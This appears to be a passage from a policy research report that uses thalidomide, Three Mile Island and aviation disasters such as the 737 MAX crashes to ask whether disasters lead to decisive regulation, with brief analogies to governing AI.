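Kefauver's bill already existed when the public became alarmed, so Congress could strengthen and trim it within weeks. A new bill would have needed its own hearings and drafting. Much the same had happened in 1938. Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed the law to national shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation, but without the investigation Congress would have had much less to pass. The disaster helped only the parts of his programme that concerned safe and effective drugs.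 It did not help the price controls, which did not survive. Their supporters could not plausibly say that cheaper pills would have protected anyone from thalidomide.

The FDA also had the legal power to keep the drug off the market before anyone had proved it harmful. If Merrell had needed no permission to sell it, Kelsey could have done little until the birth defects became known. The countercase's thalidomide example therefore comes from a country that already had a regulator with authority over new products. West Germany and Britain had no equivalent system of approval before sale, and both adopted reforms afterwards.

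In the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson dispute the usual account of Kelsey's success. They point out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the birth defects became known, and argue that it would probably have approved the drug eventually. Perhaps it would have, but Kelsey's delay kept the drug off the US market long enough for doctors abroad to discover the danger, after terrible harm to patients in their countries. That protection depended on other countries using the drug first, so it would not have worked if every government had waited.

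The disaster was hard to dismiss because its victims were infants with a striking and rare injury. But it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because the harm built up over several years, most of it happened abroad, and American officials knew about it well before the public did. It drew sudden, widespread attention only with the *Post* article, which appeared because Kefauver wanted publicity for his stalled bill. He clearly fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur, and the months of inaction after Taussig's warning suggest that the law might have been much weaker without him.

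Investigators could also trace the injuries to one product. Phocomelia was so rare that a cluster stood out, and many of the mothers had taken thalidomide. A drug that slightly raised the rate of a common illness would have been much harder to identify. Doctors still took about four years from the drug's German launch to make the connection, but governments and companies then knew exactly what to withdraw.

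### A remedy for a different problem

The main new requirement in the 1962 law, that manufacturers prove their drugs were effective, did not address the danger that thalidomide had revealed. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative and relieved morning sickness, so it might have met that requirement. The requirement came from Kefauver's hearings, where the complaint had been that patients were paying for useless products.

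Other parts of the law fitted the disaster better. Controls on research addressed how Merrell had distributed the drug to American patients, and positive approval meant that a future reviewer would not have to act within 60 days to block a drug. The value of animal testing was less certain. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. It calls the 1938 and 1962 laws examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That description fits the speed of the final votes better than the content of the laws, since Congress had been considering versions of both for years.

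An ineffective drug can also be unsafe because patients may take it instead of one that works. For this reason, even before 1962 the FDA sometimes required proof that a drug worked if it was for a deadly disease that already had a treatment. This argument justifies testing effectiveness in general, but such testing would not have helped the mothers who took thalidomide.

### Did the law keep useful drugs from patients?

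The economist Sam Peltzman published an influential attack on the amendments in 1973. In his data, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) explains that he built a statistical model from data for 1948 to 1962 to estimate what would have happened without the law, then compared its predictions with the later figures.

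Peltzman argued that the fall in new drugs deprived patients of useful ones. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary, reports his conclusions that the law halved the number of new drugs without reducing the proportion that were ineffective, and that it doubled the cost of developing a drug. He put the net cost of the resulting illness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins replied in the *Journal of Political Economy* with *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). Other economists later used Britain as a comparison, because American drug development might have changed after 1962 for reasons other than the law, and a model built on earlier years cannot rule those out by itself.

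If a third of the drugs the FDA had cleared before 1962 were ineffective, then a simple count of new drugs exaggerates what patients lost. But the FDA's review of those older drugs does not show that the proportion improved after 1962, so it does not refute Peltzman on that point. An essay in the Cato Institute's archive says policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to measure whether regulators were approving drugs too readily or too slowly. One difficulty is that patients who die for want of a drug that nobody developed usually cannot be identified, unlike those injured by a bad drug.

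Peltzman's finding is evidence that governments can restrain an industry after a disaster. He complained that the law had stopped too much. According to the FDA, the debate about slow approvals faded after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. But the economic argument has continued, and *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

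## What did Three Mile Island change in US nuclear regulation?

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, caused no proven deaths. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and imposed new requirements on plants across the country, mostly using powers it already had. Congress voted down a six-month halt to new reactor construction, although it had rewritten the drug law within three months of the thalidomide story.

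### The accident and the public's reaction

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's Unit 2 failed. The reactor shut down automatically, but pressure in its cooling system rose. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, and no instrument measured how much water covered the core. The operators thought the system was close to overfilling, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted.

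Very little radiation escaped. The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. In May 1979, as J. Samuel Walker recounts in his history *Three Mile Island*, federal experts estimated that the release would eventually cause about one extra fatal cancer among everyone living within 50 miles, an increase too small to detect among the cancers that would occur anyway.

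People were alarmed mainly by what might have happened. NRC experts disagreed for much of a weekend about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could explode, then agreed that it contained no oxygen and was harmless. By that Sunday about 135,000 people, more than a fifth of those living within 20 miles, had left home. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown that a power company tries to cover up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an EA Forum post, reports that the accident took up 40% of evening television news in its first week. Earlier American nuclear accidents, some of them fatal, had attracted far less attention.

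Within a month of the accident, Americans were almost evenly divided about building more nuclear plants. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, cites polls in which support fell from 57% in the month before the accident to 46% a month after it, while opposition rose from 30% to 45%. Walker reports another poll in which 65% of people opposed closing all operating reactors.

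### The licensing pause and the new rules

No company could build or run a reactor without a licence from the NRC. As an independent agency, the NRC could withhold licences without asking the president or Congress, and it did so while it reviewed its own safety programme.

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, described the original fault as small and unimportant. The commission's report, published that October, found serious shortcomings in how both the government and the power companies managed nuclear power. But according to *Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, a critical column on the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's website, the industry was relieved that the report did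 not call for a halt to licensing.

On 7 December, President Carter accepted nearly all of the commission's 44 recommendations (Carter, 1979, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*). He promised the NRC a new chairman from outside the agency, with more authority in an emergency. He endorsed the licensing pause but urged the NRC to end it within six months. He said that one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day, and that events in Iran had just shown the danger of depending on imported oil.

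The NRC was already close to resuming licensing. By April 1980 it had allowed three new plants to load fuel, and in July it began letting them run at 5% of full power for tests, according to an internal NRC review (1980). Full licensing took longer to recover. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) noted that many of the agency's staff were still working on safety reviews instead of applications, and that about 11 nearly complete plants had no licence.

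The NRC turned the lessons of the accident into an action plan and used the plan to set requirements for new licences. Many of the changes it made after 1979 addressed specific failures at Three Mile Island. Plants had to retrain their operators and improve their relief valves, backup water supplies, automatic shutdown systems and control-room instruments. The NRC also expanded an inspection programme it had begun in 1977, so that at least two of its inspectors worked full-time at every plant.

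Existing reactors kept operating but produced less. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, their average output fell from 64.5% of the maximum possible in 1978 to 56.3% in 1980, and did not return to the 1978 level until 1990. Long shutdowns to install new equipment probably explain part of the fall. Physics Today reports that Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which the accident had not damaged, did not restart until 1985.

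Emergency planning had been one of the system's weakest parts. During the crisis, NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie told colleagues that he and Pennsylvania's governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Twenty-five states with nuclear plants, including Pennsylvania, had no NRC-approved evacuation plan, according to *Emergency Evacuation Plans for Nuclear Plants* (1979) by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. The new rules required plants to notify the NRC immediately of any significant event and to test their response plans several times a year. Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsibility for planning outside the plants, and state and local officials now join its drills.

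Within nine months of the accident, the power companies also created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The EA Forum post argues that this self-regulation improved safety more than the government's reforms did, because the industry's staff had more technical knowledge than the NRC's. The NRC credits both, and their effects are hard to separate because they happened at the same time. INPO alone would not count as decisive regulation, but its members also answered to the NRC, which could refuse them a licence.

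### Why Congress did not order a halt

At first, a halt to new nuclear construction looked likely. Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House Interior Committee, said just after the accident that it should at least bring a moratorium, according to the newspaper report *Blow to Carter scheme*. In May his committee voted 23 to 7 for a six-month ban on new construction permits, proposed by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. By then Udall opposed the ban. House Speaker Thomas O'Neill still expected it to pass, The Press reported in *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants* (1979).

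The full House and the Senate were much more cautious:

| Date in 1979 | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | House | No new operating licences in states without an approved emergency plan | 147 | 235 |
| 17 July | Senate | Six-month halt to construction permits | 35 | 57 |
| 26 July | House | Cancel the Clinch River experimental reactor | 182 | 237 |
| 29 November | House | Make the NRC report which reactors met its safety rules | 217 | 161 |
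| 29 November | House | Six-month halt to construction permits | 135 | 254 |

The House figures come from Kahn. The Senate figures come from the League of Conservation Voters' *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979), although the League's *Nuclear Power* (1979) counts 34 votes in favour.

The House was willing to pay for more safety, voting 350 to 10 to give the NRC another $5 million to train inspectors. But it rejected Markey's ban by almost two to one, only a month after the Kemeny Commission published its criticism of the NRC. The proposed ban was mild. According to the League's *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979), it exempted plants already under construction and would have delayed at most eight others.

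The administration opposed the ban, and fear of oil shortages strengthened its case. Delay probably also helped the ban's opponents. Markey won easily in committee six weeks after the accident but lost badly on the floor six months later, which fits Birkland's view that defenders of existing policy can often win by waiting.

The vote may still understate how far Congress would have gone. The NRC had already stopped issuing construction permits, so Markey's amendment was partly symbolic. If the agency had kept issuing permits, more members might have voted for a ban. The pause may therefore have relieved the pressure for drastic action, as early measures do in the friction model. The 1979 votes were not unusual, however. Across five environmental disasters, Kahn found that representatives were on average less likely to support the related bills.

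### Did the accident end American reactor building?

Many people believe, like the LessWrong writer lc, that regulation after the accident put an end to new American reactors, but the collapse in orders came first. These are the Energy Information Administration's figures:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
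| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 |

Power companies and government agencies were placing few new reactor orders by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, and in the four years before the accident, 13 reactors were ordered and 37 were cancelled. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 came before 1979 and 71 came in 1979 or later.

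*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, 2011) attributes the decline mostly to economics. Electricity demand grew about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, and companies planned their plants for that growth. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth dropped to about 3%. Companies usually aim to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984.

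Reactors were an especially bad investment in these conditions because they cost so much and took so long to build. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* records that by September 1974 companies had already postponed 70 of the reactors they had ordered, as inflation made it harder to raise money. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, while companies were still borrowing for half-built plants. Companies had also raised their own costs by starting to build some reactors with only a tenth of the design finished. A 1978 law hurt the industry further by letting independent producers compete, which increasingly shifted the risk of cost overruns from customers to investors.

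Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed reactors already under construction. Building times rose sharply for plants begun in 1973 and 1974, which would have been partly built when the rules changed. But demand also weakened and interest rates soared while those plants were being built, and Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone can say precisely how much each factor contributed. They add that France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays without an accident of this kind.

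Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. The second claim is wrong if taken literally, since the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of the country's electricity rose from 11% to 19%. The NRC issued 51 full-power operating licences between 1980 and 1996. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, one of the last reactors from that era, started up in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

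All of that growth came from reactors that companies had ordered before the accident, so a weaker version of the claim could still be right, that the accident stopped orders from recovering once the surplus of electricity had gone. Regulation cannot have been the only obstacle, though. In May 1992 the House voted 254 to 160 to replace separate construction and operating licences with a single one (*Bush Nuclear Proposal Prevails in House*, Los Angeles Times, 1992). The NRC adopted new licensing rules, but nobody had ordered a reactor by the end of 2003.

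### An industry that had already lost its protection

The political decline of nuclear power also began before the accident. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how the industry lost the friendly political and regulatory environment it had enjoyed since 1954, when Congress first let private companies develop reactors. Many of the scholars it cites consider the late 1960s and early 1970s more important than 1979. Baumgartner and Jones likewise found that the policy monopoly over nuclear power had collapsed by 1974. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama further damaged the industry's reputation, as did three former General Electric engineers who joined anti-nuclear groups.

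By 1979, nuclear power faced organised critics with allies in the wider environmental movement and in Congress. The same accident 15 years earlier might have changed much less, because fewer people would have been ready to exploit it.

Outsiders had been challenging nuclear policy for a decade before the accident, but it took a meltdown to change how the NRC dealt with the companies it licensed. John Ahearne, the NRC commissioner whom Carter made temporary chairman, later wrote that technical professionals at the NRC and in the industry had been comfortable settling problems together before the accident. In *Regulatory Impact of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident*, Ahearne (1989) considered the end of that relationship the accident's most fundamental effect.

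Three Mile Island is good evidence for one part of the countercase. If a regulator already controls who may operate, a government can stop new approvals at once and impose strict rules within about a year, even when nobody has demonstrably died. Where AI developers don't need permission to operate, officials would first have to obtain the power that the NRC had in 1979. The accident is much weaker evidence that legislators would order a halt themselves, since Congress rejected even a short and largely symbolic one. The long gap in reactor orders also doesn't show that a disaster can shut down an industry, because power companies were already abandoning reactors they could not afford and did not need. AI developers with plenty of customers would have strong reasons to resist.

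## How have air crashes produced aviation rules?

Air crashes have produced a long series of rules because the United States keeps permanent staff to find out why aircraft crash, and a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that can act on their findings. This system can respond within days, but after the Grand Canyon collision of 1956 and the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, the government took its most forceful step only after more people had died in similar accidents.

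### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956, a TWA airliner bound for Kansas City and a United airliner bound for Chicago left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Their routes crossed, but their flight plans kept them 2,000 feet apart in altitude. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, the TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet to avoid turbulence, and a controller refused because the United flight was using that altitude. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds. The controller agreed, which made the pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft.

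Flying above the clouds still took the TWA aircraft to 21,000 feet. By about 10:13, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both flights were at that height and expected to cross the same line at 10:31. The rules did not require controllers to warn flights outside controlled airspace, and the controller gave no warning. The aircraft collided at about 10:31, killing all 128 people on board the two flights.

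The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then investigated accidents, concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. It could not establish why, and its report made no recommendations. President Dwight Eisenhower (1958), in his *Special Message to the Congress*, drew the broader lesson that keeping aircraft apart should not depend on chance or pilots' eyesight.

Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and radar covered only the areas around large airports. The FAA counts 65 mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 to 1955 in its chronology (2022), but 80 in its account of the Grand Canyon accident. None of the 80 involved two large airliners, which may explain why they attracted so little attention.

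### Why the proposals were ready

Officials had begun work on the problem well before the collision. In December 1955, a group of outside experts called for a full study of the country's aviation needs, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*. Eisenhower gave the job to Edward Curtis, a retired general, in February 1956. A House subcommittee opened hearings on the government's role in aviation five days before the collision.

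Funds for air traffic facilities rose from $16 million in the 1956 financial year to $75 million in 1957. In August 1957 Congress created a temporary body, the Airways Modernization Board, to develop a new control system. The bill followed Curtis's draft almost word for word. Curtis had by then delivered his final report, which warned of "a crisis in the making" and recommended a permanent, independent aviation agency. Congress asked for a plan to create one by 15 January 1959, and the airlines' trade association endorsed the idea.

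Meanwhile, pilots in good weather could still fly through the main high-altitude airspace without a controller's permission. Two more collisions followed in the spring of 1958, each between an airliner and a military jet.

| Date in 1958 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April | Collision near Las Vegas kills 49 people |
| 20 May | Collision over Maryland kills 12 people |
| 21 May | Members of both chambers introduce bills for a new agency |
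| 28 May | CAB adopts a rule allowing routes on which every aircraft needs a controller's approval |
| 13 June | Eisenhower asks Congress to act |
| 14 July | Senate passes the bill by voice vote |
| 4 August | House passes its version by voice vote |
| 23 August | Eisenhower signs the Federal Aviation Act |

The Act became law 95 days after the Maryland collision, about as long as the drug law took after the first big newspaper story on thalidomide. *Air Law*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, says it took several tragedies to awaken Congress. Eisenhower's message suggests the collisions had a smaller effect. He had intended to propose the agency early in the next session, and the Maryland collision persuaded him not to wait. The 1958 collisions therefore brought the law forward, perhaps by less than a year. The Grand Canyon collision may have mattered more, because it happened while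 Curtis was still writing and gave his proposals an obvious justification.

Congress also faced much less resistance than it would over drug regulation in 1962. The airlines wanted the agency, and the Commerce and Defense departments, which stood to lose powers to it, supported the plan in Cabinet.

### What the 1958 Act centralised

Before the Act, the CAB wrote the safety rules, and the Civil Aeronautics Administration, part of the Commerce Department, enforced them and controlled civil air traffic. The armed forces ran their own systems. A committee was supposed to coordinate them all, but Elwood Quesada, the retired general who became the FAA's first head, thought it was hopelessly divided by conflicting interests.

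The new Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967, took over safety rules, enforcement, air traffic control and research. It also gained authority over both civil and military use of the airspace, so one agency could keep fighters away from airliners. Congress left accident investigation with the CAB, although Curtis had wanted the new agency to do it. The Act also required the FAA to promote civil aviation, which was in tension with its role as regulator.

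Centralisation did not solve the problem at once. In December 1960, TWA and United airliners collided again, this time over New York, killing 134 people. Controllers still needed long-range radar and more controlled airspace, which took years to provide.

### How investigators turn a crash into a rule

Investigators need evidence that survives the crash. The CAB first required flight recorders on some airliners in 1941, but withdrew the rule in 1944 because operators could not maintain the devices in wartime. It adopted another rule in 1947 and withdrew it a day before it was due to take effect, because no reliable recorder was readily available. A third rule, adopted in August 1957, lasted and made airlines record the time, airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration on large aircraft that could fly above 25,000 feet. The CAB later dropped the altitude threshold.

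The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American air accidents since 1967. In 1974, Congress separated it completely from the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) explains that an investigator inside the department would not be objective, because an accident may expose the department's own failings.

The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how investigators collect wreckage, recordings and maintenance records, work out the sequence of events, and publish a finding of probable cause, usually within 12 to 24 months. The board lets manufacturers, airlines and other organisations take part and supply expertise, which helps it handle about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. It cannot make rules, so it issues safety recommendations. Recipients don't have to adopt them, but the FAA notes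 that each must formally reply and explain what it is or is not doing.

The FAA has two main ways to make a recommendation binding. One is an airworthiness directive, which it can issue when an aircraft has a dangerous fault that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The federal regulation *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (eCFR, 2002) makes these directives legally enforceable. In an emergency, the FAA can issue one without first asking for comments, according to its *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*.

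A directive works well for a faulty part, but the Grand Canyon collision produced none because neither aircraft was defective. To change how pilots fly or what all airliners must carry, the FAA normally has to write a regulation. It publishes a proposal, invites comments, and compares the expected costs and benefits before issuing a final rule.

The process can move quickly when the danger is local and obvious. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations on 7 March, long before finishing its investigation, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. But collisions between military aircraft and airliners had already persuaded Congress to create the FAA in 1958.

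### Why some recommendations take years

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 NTSB recommendations that the board has closed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows a rate between 80% and 83% in every year from 1988 to 2008. These rates cover every kind of transport, not just aviation, and leave out recommendations that are still open.

*Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined the recommendations the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. Nearly a quarter had been either closed after an unacceptable response from the FAA or replaced after another crash. Another 187 were still open, 15 of them for more than a decade. In one from 2016, the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on all charter and air taxi flights. The board has repeated that recommendation five times, after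 accidents that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

Cost is a common reason for delay. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told reporters that the agency has to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would improve safety.

TWA Flight 800 shows how long that can take even after a notorious disaster. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile, and the FBI ran a criminal inquiry for 16 months. In December 1996, during that inquiry, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make fuel tanks less likely to explode. The NTSB's final report in 2000 concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre wing tank. Investigators could not be certain what had ignited it, but thought a short circuit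 was the most likely cause.

The FAA first concentrated on removing possible sources of sparks, and issued a rule on them in 2001. The other approach was to fill the empty space in the tank with nitrogen so that the vapour could not burn. The industry considered this too expensive until FAA engineers developed a simpler system. In July 2008, 12 years after the explosion, the FAA required airlines to reduce the flammability of the tanks and gave them about nine more years to refit existing aircraft.

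The FAA could not easily have solved this problem by grounding planes. Many types of airliner had similar tanks, so a grounding would have stopped much of the country's air travel to prevent a kind of explosion that happened only once every several years. The small number of expected deaths also made an expensive remedy hard to justify in a cost-benefit analysis. Public attention moved on long before the final rule appeared, but permanent staff at the FAA and NTSB kept working on the problem.

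### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Boeing had fitted it with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin eight days later. The FAA then issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add flight manual instructions for dealing with unwanted nose-down movements. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*.

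According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA itself did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. While Boeing rewrote the software, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to follow the new instructions.

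Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two flights to 346. Authorities then grounded the aircraft, or banned it from their airspace, in this order:

| Date in March 2019 | Authorities |
|---|---|
| 11 | China, Ethiopia, Indonesia |
| 12 | Singapore, the European Union and others |
| 13 | Hong Kong, Thailand, Lebanon, then Canada and the United States |

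Sito and Lee reported in *Aviation regulators of China, elsewhere ordered Boeing's 737 MAX 8 to stop* that China's regulator told airlines to stop flying the MAX by 6 p.m. on the day after the crash. It acted because the crash seemed similar to the Lion Air one, according to Brenda Goh of Reuters. The precaution was expensive because China had 96 of the aircraft, about a quarter of all those in operation, according to the South China Morning Post.

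The FAA wanted evidence that the same fault had caused both crashes. Early on 13 March, Fortune (2019) reported that the agency still saw no safety problem with the MAX. The agency issued an emergency order later that day, after satellite tracking data and wreckage had strengthened the link between the crashes (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022).

Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. One drafted an estimate that the risk of another fatal crash was 13 times higher than the agency's standard allowed. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* adds that engineers put the chance of an accident within 60 days at 25% if nobody fixed the aircraft. Officials set the estimate aside because it lacked detailed flight data. In 2023 the inspector general found that waiting for such data was the FAA's normal practice but called the agency's procedures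 outdated, KTVZ (2023) reported. Based on the engineers' figures, it made little sense for the FAA to demand so much certainty before grounding the aircraft, since it could lift the grounding later.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to the radio station 2LT. Investigators and regulators identified seven safety issues, and Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at the same time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (September 2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and the FAA's weak oversight. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the original aircraft complied with the regulations, and the staff took this as proof that the regulations needed repair.

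Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems such as MCAS, and gives the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf. It also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not approve new airliners without a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. When the deadline arrived in December 2022, Congress exempted the two MAX models still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

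In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737-9, another version of the MAX, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries and nobody died. The FAA still grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, and later limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. The NTSB found in June 2025 that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, and that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed to the accident. The 2020 law mainly concerned how the FAA approves designs, whereas this failure happened on the production line. But the FAA responded much faster than it had after the Lion Air crash.

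### Why aviation can learn from crashes

A briefing memo for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) reports that worldwide deaths in airline accidents fell from 1,844 in 1996 to 59 in 2017, before the MAX crashes helped push them up again. Better engines, training and navigation also contributed to the decline, so crash investigations account for only part of it. Crash investigations work as well as they do because of four conditions that many other technologies lack.

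| Condition | In aviation | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents are frequent enough to study | US investigators handle about 1,200 accidents and incidents a year | Reactor meltdowns are too rare to reveal many patterns |
| Each accident is bounded | The harm is largely over when the aircraft hits the ground | An engineered virus could keep spreading |
| Engineers can find the cause | They have recorders, wreckage and other aircraft of the same design | Some drugs' side effects resemble common illnesses |
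| Regulators can stop a type at once | They know who operates it and can order them to stop | Nobody can recall software once the public has copied it |

Even aviation meets these conditions imperfectly. When Lion Air 610 crashed, the MAX had been in service for only 17 months, and after a single accident, people could still blame the pilots or the airline's maintenance. TWA 800 shows that finding a cause does not guarantee a quick remedy when many designs share the fault. Grounding one type is also relatively easy politically because airlines can use other aircraft, whereas an order to stop all flying would meet far more resistance.

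Some of these conditions are weaker for AI. A government could order a company to switch off a model that runs only on the company's servers, but it could not retrieve a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Researchers also disagree about whether investigators could diagnose an AI failure as reliably as a plane crash.

The limited scale of air crashes matters most for the case against relying on a disaster to stop dangerous AI, because it gives regulators a chance to correct a weak first response. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying while it waited for a software fix, and a second crash killed 157 people. The FAA could then ground every American MAX and prevent a third crash. If governments responded to a first AI disaster with only a bulletin and new instructions, they could correct that response only if the next disaster were also survivable.

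## How often do disasters lead to new law?

Famous cases such as thalidomide cannot show how often disasters lead to regulation, because people choose them knowing that regulation followed. To estimate how often it happens, researchers have to start with a set of disasters, whether or not regulation followed, and compare what governments did with what they would have done without the disaster.

### Why famous cases mislead

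Suppose that 100 serious disasters happen and governments respond to 20 of them with decisive regulation. A new law helps keep a disaster in textbooks and speeches, so suppose also that people remember 15 of those 20 disasters but only 10 of the other 80.

| Invented example | Regulation followed | No regulation | Share with regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disasters | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Disasters people remember | 15 | 10 | 60% |
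| Five examples chosen by an advocate | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Someone who studied only the disasters people remember would think governments act three times as often as they do. Even the true figure of 20% could exaggerate the effect of disasters, because some of the laws might have passed anyway. If governments adopted similar rules in 12 out of 100 comparable periods without a disaster, disasters would account for only about 8 of the 20 laws. President Eisenhower, for instance, was already planning to propose an aviation agency when the 1958 collisions persuaded him to do so sooner.

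Writers on AI policy also tend to start with laws and trace them back to incidents. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile incidents with driving several policy shifts, including a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves and an act on the use of AI in job interviews. That list cannot show how many similar incidents had no effect. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents". Starting with incidents and checking which ones led to laws might give a different picture.

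### Natural hazards and disaster planning

Governments that had suffered unusually severe natural disasters did not generally improve their disaster policies more than other governments did. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) reached this conclusion from data on 85 countries that had reported their progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international plan adopted in 2005 to reduce disaster risk. Each government rated itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities in areas such as early warning, education and emergency preparedness.

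The researchers measured the change in each country's average score from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They compared it with the number of disasters in 2007–2011, and with the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected. They divided each disaster figure by the country's long-term average, because a flood that is routine in one country may be exceptional in another. They calculated those averages from a database of 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011.

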